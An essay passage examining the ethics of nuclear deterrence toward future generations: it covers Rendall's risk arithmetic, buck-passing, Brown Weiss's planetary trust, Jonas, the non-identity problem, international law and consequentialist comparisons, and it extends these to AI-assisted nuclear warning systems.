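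Nye is right that one crisis changes the odds of the next, but this does not refute the argument that deterrence eventually fails. The annual risk of nuclear war already reflects whatever leaders have learned from the years without one. If that risk never drops below some fixed level above zero, the cumulative probability of war climbs towards certainty, whether or not one year affects the next. Learning can prevent this only if it keeps reducing the annual risk.

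Garwin's rate, a cut of a fifth every year, is also very demanding, because the annual risk would have to fall to about one in 80,000 after thirty years. Rendall calls this optimistic even for a liberal, someone who expects trade, democracy and international institutions to make the world more peaceful. Realists, who expect rivalry between states to continue, have no reason to predict a steady fall, and Rendall finds it odd that so many of them trust deterrence to last. Keith Payne, an American defender of deterrence, criticised abolitionists for being pessimistic about war but optimistic about disarmament. Rendall thinks Payne has a point, but that it also applies to people who are optimistic about deterrence and pessimistic about disarmament.

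The rate of decline also determines who bears the risk. On Garwin's figures, almost nine-tenths of the total risk falls in the first ten years, so the people protected by deterrence are largely the people who bear the risk of its failure. On Rendall's assumption of a constant 1 per cent, less than a tenth of the total falls in that period. Neither assumption is certain, but a steady fall is harder to defend because it requires every future government to improve on the last, and a few decades of carelessness would undo it.

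### Three tests of fairness

Rendall puts deterrence to three tests, each from a different theory of justice.

One argument comes from John Rawls, who held that fair institutions are those that self-interested people would choose if they did not know what position in society they would occupy. Rendall adds that they do not know when they will be born either. Someone who might be born in 1960, 2400 or 3700 would have to weigh perhaps a century or two of protection against thousands of years of living with the consequences of a war. Even if the population after the war were much smaller, the odds of being born into it would be high. Rendall concludes that nobody would agree to depend on thousands of nuclear weapons. This follows if war is close to inevitable, but if the total risk were 5 per cent, a person who did not know when they would be born might accept deterrence to avoid another world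 war.

The test of distributive justice requires the living to leave later people opportunities as good as their own, including a habitable planet. Rendall compares a generation that gambles with its inheritance to a father who pawns the family heirlooms and spends the money on champagne. Nobody was obliged to write *Crime and Punishment*, but since it exists, people born later have as much claim to enjoy it as people alive now.

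Utilitarians favor the policy that produces the most welfare. Rendall argues that centuries of suffering after a war would outweigh the earlier benefits of peace. If utilitarians count average welfare instead of the total, a war that killed everybody could seem less bad than one that left miserable survivors to lower the average. Rendall replies that research in the 1990s suggested some people would survive, and that a policy does not become moral because it might end in extinction.

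All three tests depend on how long the damage lasts. Rendall imagines generations A to H, with war coming in H's lifetime. H's descendants suffer too, and they get little or none of the peace. If only H suffered, a defender of deterrence could say that every generation accepted the same bargain and H was unlucky, or that seven generations of peace made up for one of war. Rendall expects the first nuclear war to stay limited, and he allows that its survivors might go on benefiting from deterrence. The loss becomes overwhelming only after a later, much larger war. The argument is weaker if societies could recover within a generation, and stronger if smoke from burning cities caused a nuclear winter with lasting effects.

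### Freedom, sacrifice and duty to one's country

Nye thinks the living owe later people liberty as well as life, and he notes that everyone accepts some risk to life, for instance by driving. Rendall replies that a driver risks a few decades of life, while a large nuclear war would threaten the conditions of life for everyone who came later. Political ideals also don't last nearly as long as species. He asks whether Crusaders with nuclear weapons would have been entitled to risk the planet to keep Jerusalem Christian. In his 2022 article he adds that Soviet rule over the United States might have lasted a few decades, while the damage from a nuclear war could have been permanent.

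The Crusader example is persuasive because hardly anyone now would risk the planet for the Crusaders' cause. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks a conqueror could hold power permanently. Rendall assumes that tyrannies end but environmental ruin may not. If AI made tyranny permanent, his comparison would be much closer.

Another objection is that counting everyone still to come would let the interests of future people override those of people alive now, because future people are so much more numerous. Rendall answers that distributive justice limits what the present must give up. Nobody has to live in a slum so that their grandchildren can live in palaces, because that would create another avoidable inequality. He concedes that utilitarianism might demand such sacrifices, so his reply works for only one of his three theories. The non-identity problem is the puzzle that a policy which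 changes who is born seems to harm none of the people born because of it. Rendall dismisses it as contrary to basic moral intuitions.

Rendall argues that even if a head of government is a trustee only for her own citizens, she may not protect them by endangering neutral countries and later generations, just as a trustee who may not give Tommy's money to charity still may not steal from Tina to increase it. He also argues that deterrence rarely serves even the nation, if the nation includes its members in the distant future. An enemy is very unlikely to launch an all-out nuclear attack on a country that has no nuclear weapons, so conventional defence, or even surrender, would usually give that country's people a better chance of surviving the next few centuries.

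Few governments could say this to their voters. Rendall makes an exception for a state that faces enemies intent on genocide and has tried every alternative. The exception is reasonable, but a frightened government will find it easy to believe that it qualifies.

### Why 200 warheads and not zero

Rendall's doubts about disarmament concern only the states that already have nuclear weapons. States without them should never acquire them, he says, even if this leaves them open to blackmail or conquest. For nuclear states, the danger of disarming is a race to rearm. If two disarmed rivals entered a crisis and one started to rebuild, the other would probably do the same rather than go to war to stop it. Both would assemble weapons in a hurry, with haphazard control over them, and the one that believed it was ahead might attack before it lost its lead. If a limited nuclear war followed, the survivors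 would probably build large arsenals and never trust a disarmament treaty again.

That reasoning depends on how quickly states could rearm. Building a bomb may take practical know-how that engineers pass on in person, and which would fade over some decades without practice. If states then needed years to rebuild, Rendall's case against disarming would largely disappear. But he doubts anyone could be confident of this as long as governments might hide weapons or continue research in secret.

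He therefore settles for minimum deterrence, an arsenal just large enough to make an attack irrational. He uses the optimists' own claims to support this. Waltz thought the threat of one or two fission bombs on Moscow would have deterred the Soviet Union. The American admiral Stansfield Turner suggested five or ten warheads would be enough. Rendall takes his figure of 200 warheads each for Russia and the United States from the physicist Harold Feiveson and his colleagues, who said it could almost as easily be 100 or 400. A war with arsenals of that size could still be far worse than either world war, but the astronomer Carl Sagan and the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco expected it to affect the climate much less than a war with present arsenals would.

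Rendall also considers other ways of limiting the damage. Neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation, could still start large fires, and simple cellars would protect people from the radiation. No one could verify a promise to aim only at military targets, because crews can retarget a missile within seconds. Missile defence faces huge technical obstacles, and without limits on weapons, it could lead the other side to build more of them.

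A smaller arsenal might tempt an enemy to try to destroy it in a surprise attack. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press pointed out that American officials seriously considered nuclear war against the Soviet Union as late as the 1960s, and that Kennedy asked about a disarming strike. Rendall doubts that a president would have acted on such a plan knowing that warheads could be falling on Washington an hour later, though he accepts that this needs more research. He suggests spreading the weapons among several submarines with one or two warheads each. He is not very worried about cheating either, because it would matter only if the cheater thought it could destroy every warhead on the other side.

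He admits that minimum deterrence might make war somewhat more likely. He would still accept a higher chance of a limited war soon to lower the chance of an unlimited one later, because then the people who are protected bear more of the risk. Only people alive today can vote on that trade, and most of them would be worse off under it.

Rendall takes seriously an objection that liberals might make: today's large arsenals keep the peace while democracy and trade spread, so cutting them too early could interrupt a process that would end the danger. But he says that if Russia and the United States want to justify their arsenals this way, they should be working much harder to bring about that more peaceful world. In the 2000 fiscal year, the United States spent $16 million on direct help for democracy in Russia. The example is dated, but a government that defends deterrence as a step toward a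 safer world should still show that it is working toward that world.

### Gardiner's buck-passing

Selfish generations can pass on risk in this way without coordinating. Stephen Gardiner explained the mechanism in *A Perfect Moral Storm*, a 2011 book about climate change. Some goods, such as fossil fuels, are "front-loaded", meaning that people enjoy the benefits now while most of the harm comes later. A generation that uses such a good gains by leaving the problem to the next, which then has the same incentive. Gardiner calls this intergenerational buck-passing.

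Rendall (2021), in *Nuclear Deterrence*, applied Gardiner's model to nuclear weapons. Most of the harm from a major war would fall on people who took no part in it, in neutral countries and above all in later generations. The weapons make such a war less likely but far more destructive, which shifts the expected harm from the present to the future. Keeping the weapons may therefore be a good gamble for any one generation if it considers only its own interests, and it can remain one until the war begins.

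The comparison with fossil fuels is inexact because nuclear war could also happen tomorrow. Rendall's 2022 article cites surveys suggesting that people know this and still put off dealing with the risk. In a study from the 1980s, 44 per cent of students at the University of New Hampshire put the chance of nuclear war before 2000 at 50 per cent or more. Only 12 per cent took part in any activity related to the arms race, although more than half were involved in other social and political causes. In another study, Americans who had not named nuclear war as the country's most important problem most often explained that it was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were problems now.

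Those answers could reflect buck-passing, but they could also reflect helplessness. Rendall cites polls in which Americans and Russians favour disarmament by all sides but doubt that it is possible, mainly because they expect other countries to block it. Someone who neglects a problem they think is unsolvable is not necessarily exploiting anyone. The distinction matters because a believable plan might persuade people who feel helpless to act, while people who gain from delay would need a different incentive.

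Officials have further reasons to delay. A war is unlikely to happen during any one official's time in office, and nobody can easily prove that a policy prevented one. Rendall notes that half-measures also let politicians appear to be acting. He thinks that moral appeals for sacrifice achieve little, and he expects more from inventions or political changes that make the weapons unnecessary. He thinks the first step is for experts to acknowledge that nuclear war is nearly certain over time if nothing changes. He also wants governments to fund research on how lasting peace, such as that between established democracies, comes about.

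### How nuclear risk differs from climate risk

Stärk (2025), in *False Twins*, accepts that nuclear deterrence and inaction on climate both wrong later generations, but thinks the nuclear injustice is harder to recognise and correct. Climate danger grows from one generation to the next because greenhouse gases build up, whereas the risk of nuclear war need not grow from year to year. If a country gets through 2026 without a nuclear war, the risk it ran that year does not carry over into 2027. Only the cumulative chance of war keeps rising, so the threat can look manageable each year.

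Somebody born in 2300 can blame people in 2026 for carbon dioxide that is still in the air, but can blame them for a war in 2290 only if they left the leaders of 2290 with little choice. Rendall's doubts about disarmament suggest that this could happen, since a state that inherits both an arsenal and an armed rival may find it dangerous to disarm. Even so, every generation that keeps the weapons shares responsibility for the 95 per cent risk over three centuries, not only the people alive at the start.

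The incentives also differ, because Stärk expects fossil fuels to lose their appeal, while the perceived benefits of deterrence are likely to last. In a summary of *False Twins* for an online forum, she traces these incentives to ideology and status, which no cheaper substitute can simply replace. She recommends looking for developments that could make deterrence obsolete while states move towards effective conventional defence. She also rejects the idea that each generation can only guard the weapons and hand them on safely, because the total risk keeps rising without a sustained commitment to disarmament.

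Finally, climate damage is becoming more visible while the memory of nuclear war fades. In a 2019 poll that Rendall cites, about a quarter of young Russians could not name any use of nuclear weapons. Stärk wants films and other media to show what a nuclear winter would do to later generations. She also warns campaigners against simply copying climate lawsuits, because courts can already see climate damage such as flooded towns but would have to imagine the victims of a nuclear war that hasn't happened.

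### Software that buys speed and software that prevents accidents

Rendall and Stärk make their case about arsenals, and the extension to AI is not theirs. That extension depends on whether an AI system's benefits last as long as its risks, and on whether later people could remove the system.

Automation that increases speed may fit the pattern of a front-loaded good. A command that gets its options in two minutes instead of two hours has an advantage as soon as it installs the software, but only until a rival installs something similar. Both sides then have to plan for an opponent that reacts faster, and officers who were at school when the decision was made inherit deadlines even shorter than the few minutes that already worry Rohlfing. If both sides used the new speed to act sooner rather than to think longer, the danger would outlast the advantage.

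The people who install a system could easily miss this, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the annual risk is 1 per cent, and that new software lowers it to 0.8 per cent for ten years. Rivals then catch up, and the faster pace on both sides raises it to 1.1 per cent from then on. After the first decade, the cumulative risk is 7.7 per cent instead of 9.6 per cent, so the officers who chose the software have good reason to be proud of it. By about year 30, the advantage has disappeared. After a century, the cumulative risk is 66 per cent, compared with 63 per cent without the software. This example can't establish how real systems behave, but it shows why a successful first decade would be poor evidence that a system was good for later generations.

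AI could also weaken Stärk's point that nuclear risk leaves nothing behind. A year of relying on software can leave officers less able to read raw sensor data, and a flaw in the code can stay hidden for decades. Both problems would remain even if the year passed without a war. In that respect, the danger would build up more like greenhouse gases.

Better safeguards against unauthorised launch, by contrast, protect both the people who pay for them and their successors. Software that helps to keep an unreliable person away from a weapon, or to spot a forged order, is useful for as long as somebody maintains it. It works without a rival falling behind, and if a rival copies it, everyone is safer. The buck-passing argument gives no reason to oppose such systems, but it suggests that governments will invest too little in them, because officials are rarely promoted for preventing accidents.

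A safeguard that permanently cut a constant annual risk of war from 1 per cent to half a per cent would roughly double the time until war became as likely as not, but the cumulative risk would still rise towards certainty. A government could also waste the gain by treating safer weapons as a reason to keep more missiles ready to fire. Rendall's cut to 200 warheads is meant to make a war smaller if one came, which a safeguard would not do. A good safeguard gives later generations time, and its value to them depends on whether somebody uses that time to reduce the risk further.

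## The case from rights, trusteeship and law

Rendall's case against large arsenals depends on how likely nuclear war is and how long its damage would last. Some philosophers and lawyers want a limit that doesn't depend on those estimates. They hold that the living have certain obligations to later people, even when breaking them would do more good than harm overall. The invented warning system saves more lives over thirty years than are lost to its hidden weakness over the following century. Someone who believes future people have rights would not accept the system for that reason alone. She would say the government wronged the people who later died if it could have removed the weakness.

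A right gives its holder a claim against someone else. Under a trust, one person manages property for another's benefit, and in many legal systems the beneficiary can be someone not yet born. Lawyers who write about future generations draw on both ideas.

### The planetary trust

Edith Brown Weiss, an American international lawyer, applied the idea of a trust to the whole planet in *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989). In her account, each generation receives the natural and cultural world from earlier generations and holds it for later ones. It is a beneficiary as well as a trustee, so it may use what it has inherited. She proposed three principles:

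- Conserving options: keep enough natural and cultural variety for later people to solve their own problems and live by their own values.
- Conserving quality: pass the planet on in no worse condition than you received it.
- Conserving access: give people living now fair access to the inheritance, and keep that access open for those who follow.

People can follow these principles without predicting what later generations will want. This partly answers Nye's point that we don't know the values of people 8,000 years from now, because a trustee who doesn't know the beneficiary's tastes can still keep choices open. Brown Weiss also allows some trade-offs, such as using up a mineral if a generation leaves its successors enough knowledge and capital to find a substitute.

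A nuclear disaster is harder to offset in this way. Rendall quotes her observation that after an accident at a nuclear power plant, later people "must bear very significant costs without having received the benefits". He thinks the same is true of deterrence.

Applying Brown Weiss's principle of options to AI in nuclear command extends her view, because she did not write about that subject. The principle would permit officers to use machine-learning software that combines satellite and radar readings to estimate how likely it is that a missile attack is under way, provided a later government could switch it off. For that to be possible, officers would have to keep practising with the raw data, and the older method would have to stay in working order. If the government let those skills disappear, using the software would break the principle even if the software never made a mistake.

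The principle of quality requires comparing the danger this generation inherited with the danger it leaves. Testing whether the software beats the old system would not be enough, because rivals may respond and officers may become less careful. The principle of access would require the government to hand on records of how engineers trained the software, how it performed and when it failed. The government could keep those records secret and still let its own successors open them, but people in other countries would live with the same danger without being able to see the evidence.

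The principle of quality has a gap when applied to nuclear risk. If each generation inherits an annual risk of 1 per cent and passes on the same risk, none leaves the world in worse condition than it found it, yet the cumulative risk climbs towards certainty. A trustee for the long term would have to reduce the risk as well as avoid adding to it.

### Jonas on gambling with humanity

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, thought that older ethics dealt mainly with neighbours and the near future, and that modern technology had made this inadequate. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which appeared in German in 1979, he proposed a new rule that the effects of an action must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". For him, the basic duty is to ensure that human beings continue to exist and live recognisably human lives. He did not base the rule on the rights of future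 people, because he thought that people who do not exist cannot claim anything.

Nobody can forecast the distant effects of a technology, so Jonas also said how to act under uncertainty. When the stakes are this high, he argued, people should give more weight to the gloomy forecast than to the hopeful one. He accepted that leaders may take great risks to escape a terrible evil, though not merely to make progress, but he held that they may never risk humanity's existence, however good the odds look.

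Jonas did not discuss warning software, but his rule would permit a program that helped officers recognise a faulty sensor and left the judgment to them. It would forbid connecting the same program to Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, because a single error could then start a war between states with large arsenals. Jonas would not accept the rarity of such errors as a justification.

His rule is less helpful when every choice is risky. The existing warning system can also fail, as the training-tape error of 1979 showed. If a government rejects good software, people remain exposed to the old errors, but installing it exposes them to new ones. Both choices have a gloomy forecast, so officials would still have to compare the probabilities.

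The scope of Jonas's rule also depends on what "genuine" means. If the rule covers only the survival of the species, it may not forbid a nuclear war that leaves some people alive. If it also covers the kind of life the survivors could lead, it forbids much more, but then someone who fears permanent tyranny could use it to defend deterrence.

### People who would not otherwise exist

The main philosophical objection to this position is the non-identity problem, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If your parents had conceived a month later, their child would have been somebody else. A major policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century or two, hardly anyone alive would have existed under a different policy.

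Parfit's own example was a community that buries nuclear waste in a place that will be safe for centuries and enjoys a higher standard of living as a result. Much later, an earthquake releases the radiation and kills thousands of people, none of whom would have been born if the community had chosen the safer policy.

Rendall notes that the same problem applies to deterrence, because a country that relies on nuclear weapons will have different descendants from one that relies on conventional forces. Suppose a government chooses nuclear weapons in 2026 and war comes in 2230. A woman of forty, who has had a good life until then, dies of radiation sickness. If the government had built up its conventional army instead, she would never have been born, so the choice did not make her worse off. If harming someone means making her worse off, the government did not harm her or the other victims.

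The puzzle applies only to the people who created the danger long before the launch, and only to their effects on people who were not yet alive when the government made its choice. The leaders who launch the missiles in 2230 plainly harm her, because she already exists by then. The puzzle is still a serious problem for the rights view, which is meant to restrain the people who created the danger.

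Rendall dismisses the puzzle because it would mean that a generation could squander the world's resources without harming anyone in the far future. Parfit also found this hard to believe, but he took it as a reason to look for a better moral principle. The implausible conclusion shows that the argument contains a mistake but doesn't identify it. An official deciding about warheads may not need to know what the mistake is, but someone developing a theory of rights does.

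Rendall adds that the puzzle arises only if the victims' lives are worth living. After a nuclear war, people's lives might be so wretched that they could blame earlier generations for creating the conditions they were born into. He is right about such cases, but they are only the worst outcomes. The woman in the example had forty good years, and many people born after a limited war would probably still be glad to be alive.

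Another reply is that a person can be wronged without being made worse off. The philosopher James Woodward argued in 1986 that an airline wrongs a man if it refuses to sell him a ticket because of his race, even if the plane then crashes and the refusal saves his life. In the same way, the woman in 2230 could have a right not to be exposed to mass killing, even though she owes her existence to the policy that exposed her to it. The right belongs to whoever is alive at the time, so nobody in 2026 needs to know who she will be.

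Parfit considered replies of this kind and noted that such people might waive their rights, since they could not have had both life and safety. Some probably would, but a government should not assume that millions of people will do so, and someone who is glad to exist can still object to the danger.

Another approach is to say that the living have duties they owe to no particular person. Parfit proposed that if the same number of people will live whatever we choose, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. Under this principle, the government acted badly in 2026 if people in 2230 fare worse than the people who would have lived instead, and nobody has to identify a victim. Jonas's duty to keep humanity going avoids the problem in a similar way.

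Brown Weiss gives the rights to generations as groups, so the generation of 2230 will hold them whoever its members turn out to be. But a generation is simply the people alive at a certain time, so unlike a nation, it cannot survive a complete change of members. A different policy might therefore produce a different generation, and the puzzle would then apply to generations as well.

If a duty is owed to no one in particular, it is harder for defenders of the rights view to explain why it should outweigh a large benefit to somebody else. Parfit's principle compares how well people fare, which is close to adding up effects, and it does not apply when a war changes how many people are born. Woodward's reply fits the rights view better because, on his account, a particular person still has a complaint.

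### Whether people can have rights before they exist

Wilfred Beckerman and Joanna Pasek made a simpler objection in *Justice, Posterity and the Environment* (2001), arguing that people who do not exist cannot have anything, so they cannot have rights. Beckerman and Pasek agreed that the living should take account of future people's interests, but denied that this was a matter of justice.

Rendall argues that a terrorist who planted a time bomb that killed a dozen children eighty years later would have violated their rights, even though they were not born when he planted it and he was dead when it went off. Rendall also cites the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who pointed out that the law already protects an unborn child's claim to property, provided the child is later born. Future people cannot demand their rights today, but babies have rights even though they cannot demand them either.

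The bomb example is a good answer to Beckerman and Pasek but a weaker one to Parfit, because the children would have existed without the bomb and it clearly makes them worse off.

Even if later people will have rights, it isn't obvious what those rights cover. *Governing the Rule Space* (Uricchio and Scagliola, 2026) mentions a dispute over whether anyone could enforce the rights of future generations now, or whether those generations will have rights only to the resources that exist in their own time. The narrower view seems wrong about killing, as the time bomb example shows, but it is more plausible about opportunities. If a hidden flaw in warning software kills people in 2090, that looks like a violation of their rights. It is less clear that anyone has violated a right if officers in 2090 have merely lost the skill of reading raw sensor data, although Brown Weiss would count the loss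 as a failure of trusteeship.

Risk is a further difficulty, and probably a greater one for decisions about AI, because warning software may never cause a war, whereas the terrorist's bomb is certain to explode. If exposing later people to any risk violated their rights, the living could do almost nothing, not even keep the old sensors. Supporters of rights therefore need a threshold, and a sensible one would forbid serious risks that the living could avoid without an unreasonable burden, especially if the people exposed get none of the benefit. Deciding which risks are serious and which burdens are unreasonable requires some weighing of burdens against benefits, but the threshold would still rule out leaving a dangerous flaw in place merely because repairs were expensive.

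### What the law says about nuclear weapons and later generations

The International Court of Justice came closest to ruling on the question in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion for the UN General Assembly. The court wrote that using nuclear weapons would seriously endanger future generations, because radiation could damage the environment, food and the seas, and cause illness and genetic defects in people born later. It held that anyone applying the laws of war to these weapons had to take that into account.

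The judges treated harm to later people as a fact to consider under existing law, and did not recognise separate rights for them. They found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally break the laws of war, but could not decide whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. They also declined to rule on the policy of deterrence.

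The judges split seven to seven on this finding, and the President of the Court used his casting vote. According to *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court*, the narrow majority is misleading in one important sense, because three of the judges voted against the finding on the grounds that nuclear weapons were unlawful in every circumstance.

One of the three was Christopher Weeramantry of Sri Lanka. In a dissent that the International Court of Justice (1996) published with its opinion, he wrote that "no one generation is entitled, for whatever purpose, to inflict such damage" on those that follow. The phrase "for whatever purpose" makes this a clear statement of the rights view because it excludes the exception that the majority kept open.

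Weeramantry based his conclusion partly on how long radioactive material lasts. The half-life of a substance, the time in which half of any quantity decays, is about 30 years for caesium-137 and 24,100 years for plutonium-239. Less than 1 per cent remains after seven half-lives, which is a little over two centuries for caesium-137 and almost 170,000 years for plutonium-239. These times alone do not measure the danger, because a substance that decays slowly gives off less radiation at any moment than the same number of atoms of a substance that decays quickly.

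Weeramantry also cited testimony from Lijon Eknilang of the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons. She described birth abnormalities that islanders had never seen before the tests. The mayor of Hiroshima spoke of children whose brains had not developed properly because their mothers were exposed to radiation during pregnancy, a kind of injury that is well established. Weeramantry also treated inherited genetic damage as proven in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but long-running studies of tens of thousands of survivors' children, conceived after the bombings, have not found a clear increase in inherited disorders. His argument about later generations is therefore stronger on environmental damage and injury in the womb than on heredity.

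Weeramantry thought that the rights of future generations were already part of international law. He cited treaties on ocean dumping, endangered species and world heritage, and legal scholarship such as Brown Weiss's. Those treaties bind the states that joined them, but they show less than he claimed. When a state promises other states that it will preserve a monument for later generations, it accepts a duty, but this does not give a person born in 2200 a right that somebody could enforce against a nuclear arsenal.

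The Court's advisory opinions are not binding, although the rules they interpret may be. The members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have a legal duty to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, and the judges agreed unanimously in 1996 that states must bring such negotiations to a conclusion. In 2014, the Marshall Islands tried to enforce this by bringing claims against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because those three had accepted the Court's general jurisdiction. In 2016, the Court dismissed all three cases because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. It did not decide whether the three states had broken the duty. A state with a real grievance could not get a ruling, and nobody has clear legal standing to bring such a case for people not yet born.

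### From responsibilities to rights

The declarations that deal most directly with future generations are not legally binding. In 1997, the member states of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, adopted a declaration on what present generations should do for later ones. It sets out responsibilities for the living and avoids giving future people rights. The member states said the living should spare later generations "the scourge of war" and avoid exposing them to the harmful effects of armed conflict and of weapons used in violation of humanitarian principles. They also said later generations should remain free to choose their own political and economic systems. Someone worried about lock-in could cite that article against AI-assisted repression, though its drafters were not writing about AI.

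The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations (2023), written by a group of legal and human rights experts, argue that human rights law has no time limit and so already protects people who will live later. They describe each generation as a trustee of the Earth and call for precaution against serious risks. They place the burden of proof on those who want to take such a risk, not on the people it might harm. If governments applied that rule to AI in nuclear command, the military would have to show that a warning system was safe enough before using it. However, the principles are the experts' reading of the law, and no government has to follow them.

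States were more cautious in the Declaration on Future Generations, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024 as part of the Pact for the Future. They promised to safeguard the needs and interests of future generations, promote peace, and manage the risks of new technologies while using their benefits. The specific commitments on weapons are elsewhere in the Pact, where governments restated the goal of a world without nuclear weapons and agreed to keep assessing the risks and opportunities of military AI. None of these commitments forbids a particular system, and the declaration creates no right that a court could enforce.

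Domestic law can be stronger. The Italian constitution now protects the environment in the interests of future generations, and Uricchio and Scagliola point out that it also limits private business on those grounds. These provisions are binding, but they concern the environment, not the command of weapons.

The International Court of Justice returned to future generations in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The court treated intergenerational equity as a guide to interpreting the law, not as a separate duty that states could breach on its own. It said that states should consider the interests of future generations and the long-term effects of their actions when deciding how to meet their existing obligations. The opinion dealt with greenhouse gas emissions, and the General Assembly had not asked about weapons or AI.

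The climate opinion might still matter for nuclear command because the judges confirmed that customary law requires states to take appropriate care to prevent significant harm to the environment. An accidental nuclear war would cause such harm, so a lawyer could argue that a state must test warning software thoroughly and keep a way to override it. The Court did not extend the duty to AI in this way, and a lawyer who did would have to deal with the secrecy of nuclear command and Stärk's warning against simply copying climate lawsuits.

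### Leo XIV on disarming AI

Pope Leo XIV reached a related position from Catholic teaching. He signed the encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* on 15 May 2026, 135 years after Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labour. In passages that Uricchio and Scagliola quote, he writes that technology is not inherently opposed to human beings and has improved their lives, but that the long-term effects of new technologies are hard to assess because nobody can fully predict where they will lead. He wants laws to contain the power of these technologies, but he says people must also ask who holds that power and what they use it for. He argues that states once directed most innovation, but that private companies working across borders now lead it, and that many have more resources than governments.

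A government may accept that it holds nuclear weapons in trust for later generations, but if it buys its warning software from a company, it may not fully understand what it is handing on. Leo's demand in the encyclical to know who holds the power would then apply to the supplier as well as the commander, although he does not himself apply it to nuclear command.

In *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) said that the encyclical expressed a conviction that artificial intelligence "needs to be disarmed", and he compared this with the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament. The comparison is loose, because nuclear disarmament means getting rid of the weapons, whereas he wants people to keep AI but stop using it for domination, exclusion and death. He had heard troubling accounts of autonomous weapons that are practically beyond human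 control, and he insisted that nobody should separate decisions about technology from conscience and responsibility. This principle clearly counts against automated retaliation, but it is much less useful for judging software that helps an officer spot a broken sensor.

Leo's concern for posterity is more general than Brown Weiss's. In the address, he mentioned parents and teachers who worry about younger generations, and people who have no voice when others make decisions. People not yet born fit that description, though he did not mention them. The encyclical also calls for cooperation between generations as a way to greater stability and peace. His most specific warning for nuclear command may be that peace is at risk when technology weakens people's critical sense, since an officer facing a false alarm needs the confidence to disbelieve it.

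## The case for counting every expected effect, and how the sum is done

A consequentialist judges a choice by its results. To decide about a warning system, she would list how each option might affect everyone, whenever they live, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. She doesn't have to settle whether unborn people have rights. The non-identity problem doesn't stop her either, because she can count an outcome as worse even if it harms no particular person. But she has to put numbers on things most people would rather not quantify, including the end of humanity.

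### What extinction would add to a nuclear war

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost everyone agrees that they are listed from best to worst. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was "very much greater" than the difference between the first and second, as quoted in The New York Review of Books.

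Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, puts rough numbers on the comparison. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports 10 billion people at a time. Peace then brings 10 billion billion years of human life. The 99 per cent war cuts the population from 8 billion to 80 million, and recovery takes at most a thousand years, so the loss is less than 8,000 billion years of life. Killing the last 1 per cent as well would lose nearly all the remaining years, which is more than a million times the first loss. This result depends on the survivors recovering. If they instead died out over a few centuries, the first war would already have caused most of the loss.

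Parfit predicted that most people would disagree with him, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019). Researchers later asked members of the British public a version of his question in which 80 per cent of people die in the middle case. Fewer than a quarter thought the step from there to extinction was the larger one, The Psychologist reports, although participants in the research strongly agreed that humanity has a duty to prevent its own extinction. A government that relied on Parfit's ranking would be acting on a view most of its voters probably don't hold, though this doesn't show that he was wrong.

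In *The Fate of the Earth*, the American writer Jonathan Schell (1982) separated the loss of the living from the loss of everyone who might have followed. He imagined a nuclear war that kills billions but leaves a few million people on a habitable planet. Then he imagined a substance that sterilises everyone without otherwise harming them. Nobody dies early, but eventually nobody is left. Schell called this a "second death", the death of the species. It would also end what the philosopher Hannah Arendt called the common world: the institutions, art and knowledge that each generation receives and hands on.

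Schell admitted that a nuclear war might well not cause extinction, but he thought this made no moral difference. He wrote that the stake is infinite and that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity", so people must act as if they knew that such a war would end the species. This reasoning makes it impossible to compare policies. If every chance of extinction counts as an infinite loss, a 10 per cent chance is no worse than one in a million, and a safeguard is worthless unless it cuts the chance to zero. Even disarmament would not do that, because, as Schell himself pointed out, states that had burned the blueprints could still rebuild their arsenals within a few decades. A consequentialist therefore needs to treat extinction as an enormous but finite loss.

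McMahan offered a more usable argument by comparing nuclear war with Soviet domination. He accepted that most scientists thought extinction unlikely, but a large war would still leave fewer people, with worse lives. A critic could answer that people who never exist lose nothing, whereas people born under Soviet rule would lose their freedom. McMahan used the non-identity problem to reply that, after some generations, everyone living under Soviet rule would owe their existence to it and so could not say it had made them worse off. The reason to prevent Soviet rule must then be that it makes the world worse. By that standard, he thought it mattered more that people exist with lives worth living than that they escape a regime he didn't expect to last forever.

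He also argued that if creating a miserable person is bad for that person, creating someone with a good life must be good for them, which gives us some reason to do it. McMahan saw that this argument implies too much. Settling a second planet might double the number of future lives, so by the same reasoning, failing to settle it would be as bad as extinction. He therefore added that extinction, unlike failing to settle the planet, would end human culture and take away the meaning of many living people's projects.

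McMahan argued only that giving up American nuclear weapons would be better than the deterrence of 1986, and he left open that a minimal arsenal might be better still. Even this conclusion depends on how a government should choose between policies that each risk disaster. The philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed that when nobody can put reliable numbers on the dangers, the rational choice is the policy least likely to end in any disaster. Suppose, with invented figures, that deterrence carries a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war and a 1 per cent chance of domination, while disarmament changes these to 2 and 10 per cent. Kavka's rule favours deterrence, because its total chance of disaster is 11 per cent and that of disarmament is 12. But if domination is a loss of 100 units and nuclear war is ten times as bad, deterrence has an expected loss of 101 units and disarmament only 30. McMahan doubted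 that the real chances favoured deterrence even under Kavka's rule. Kavka could reply that nobody has figures good enough to calculate expected losses.

### The longtermist argument

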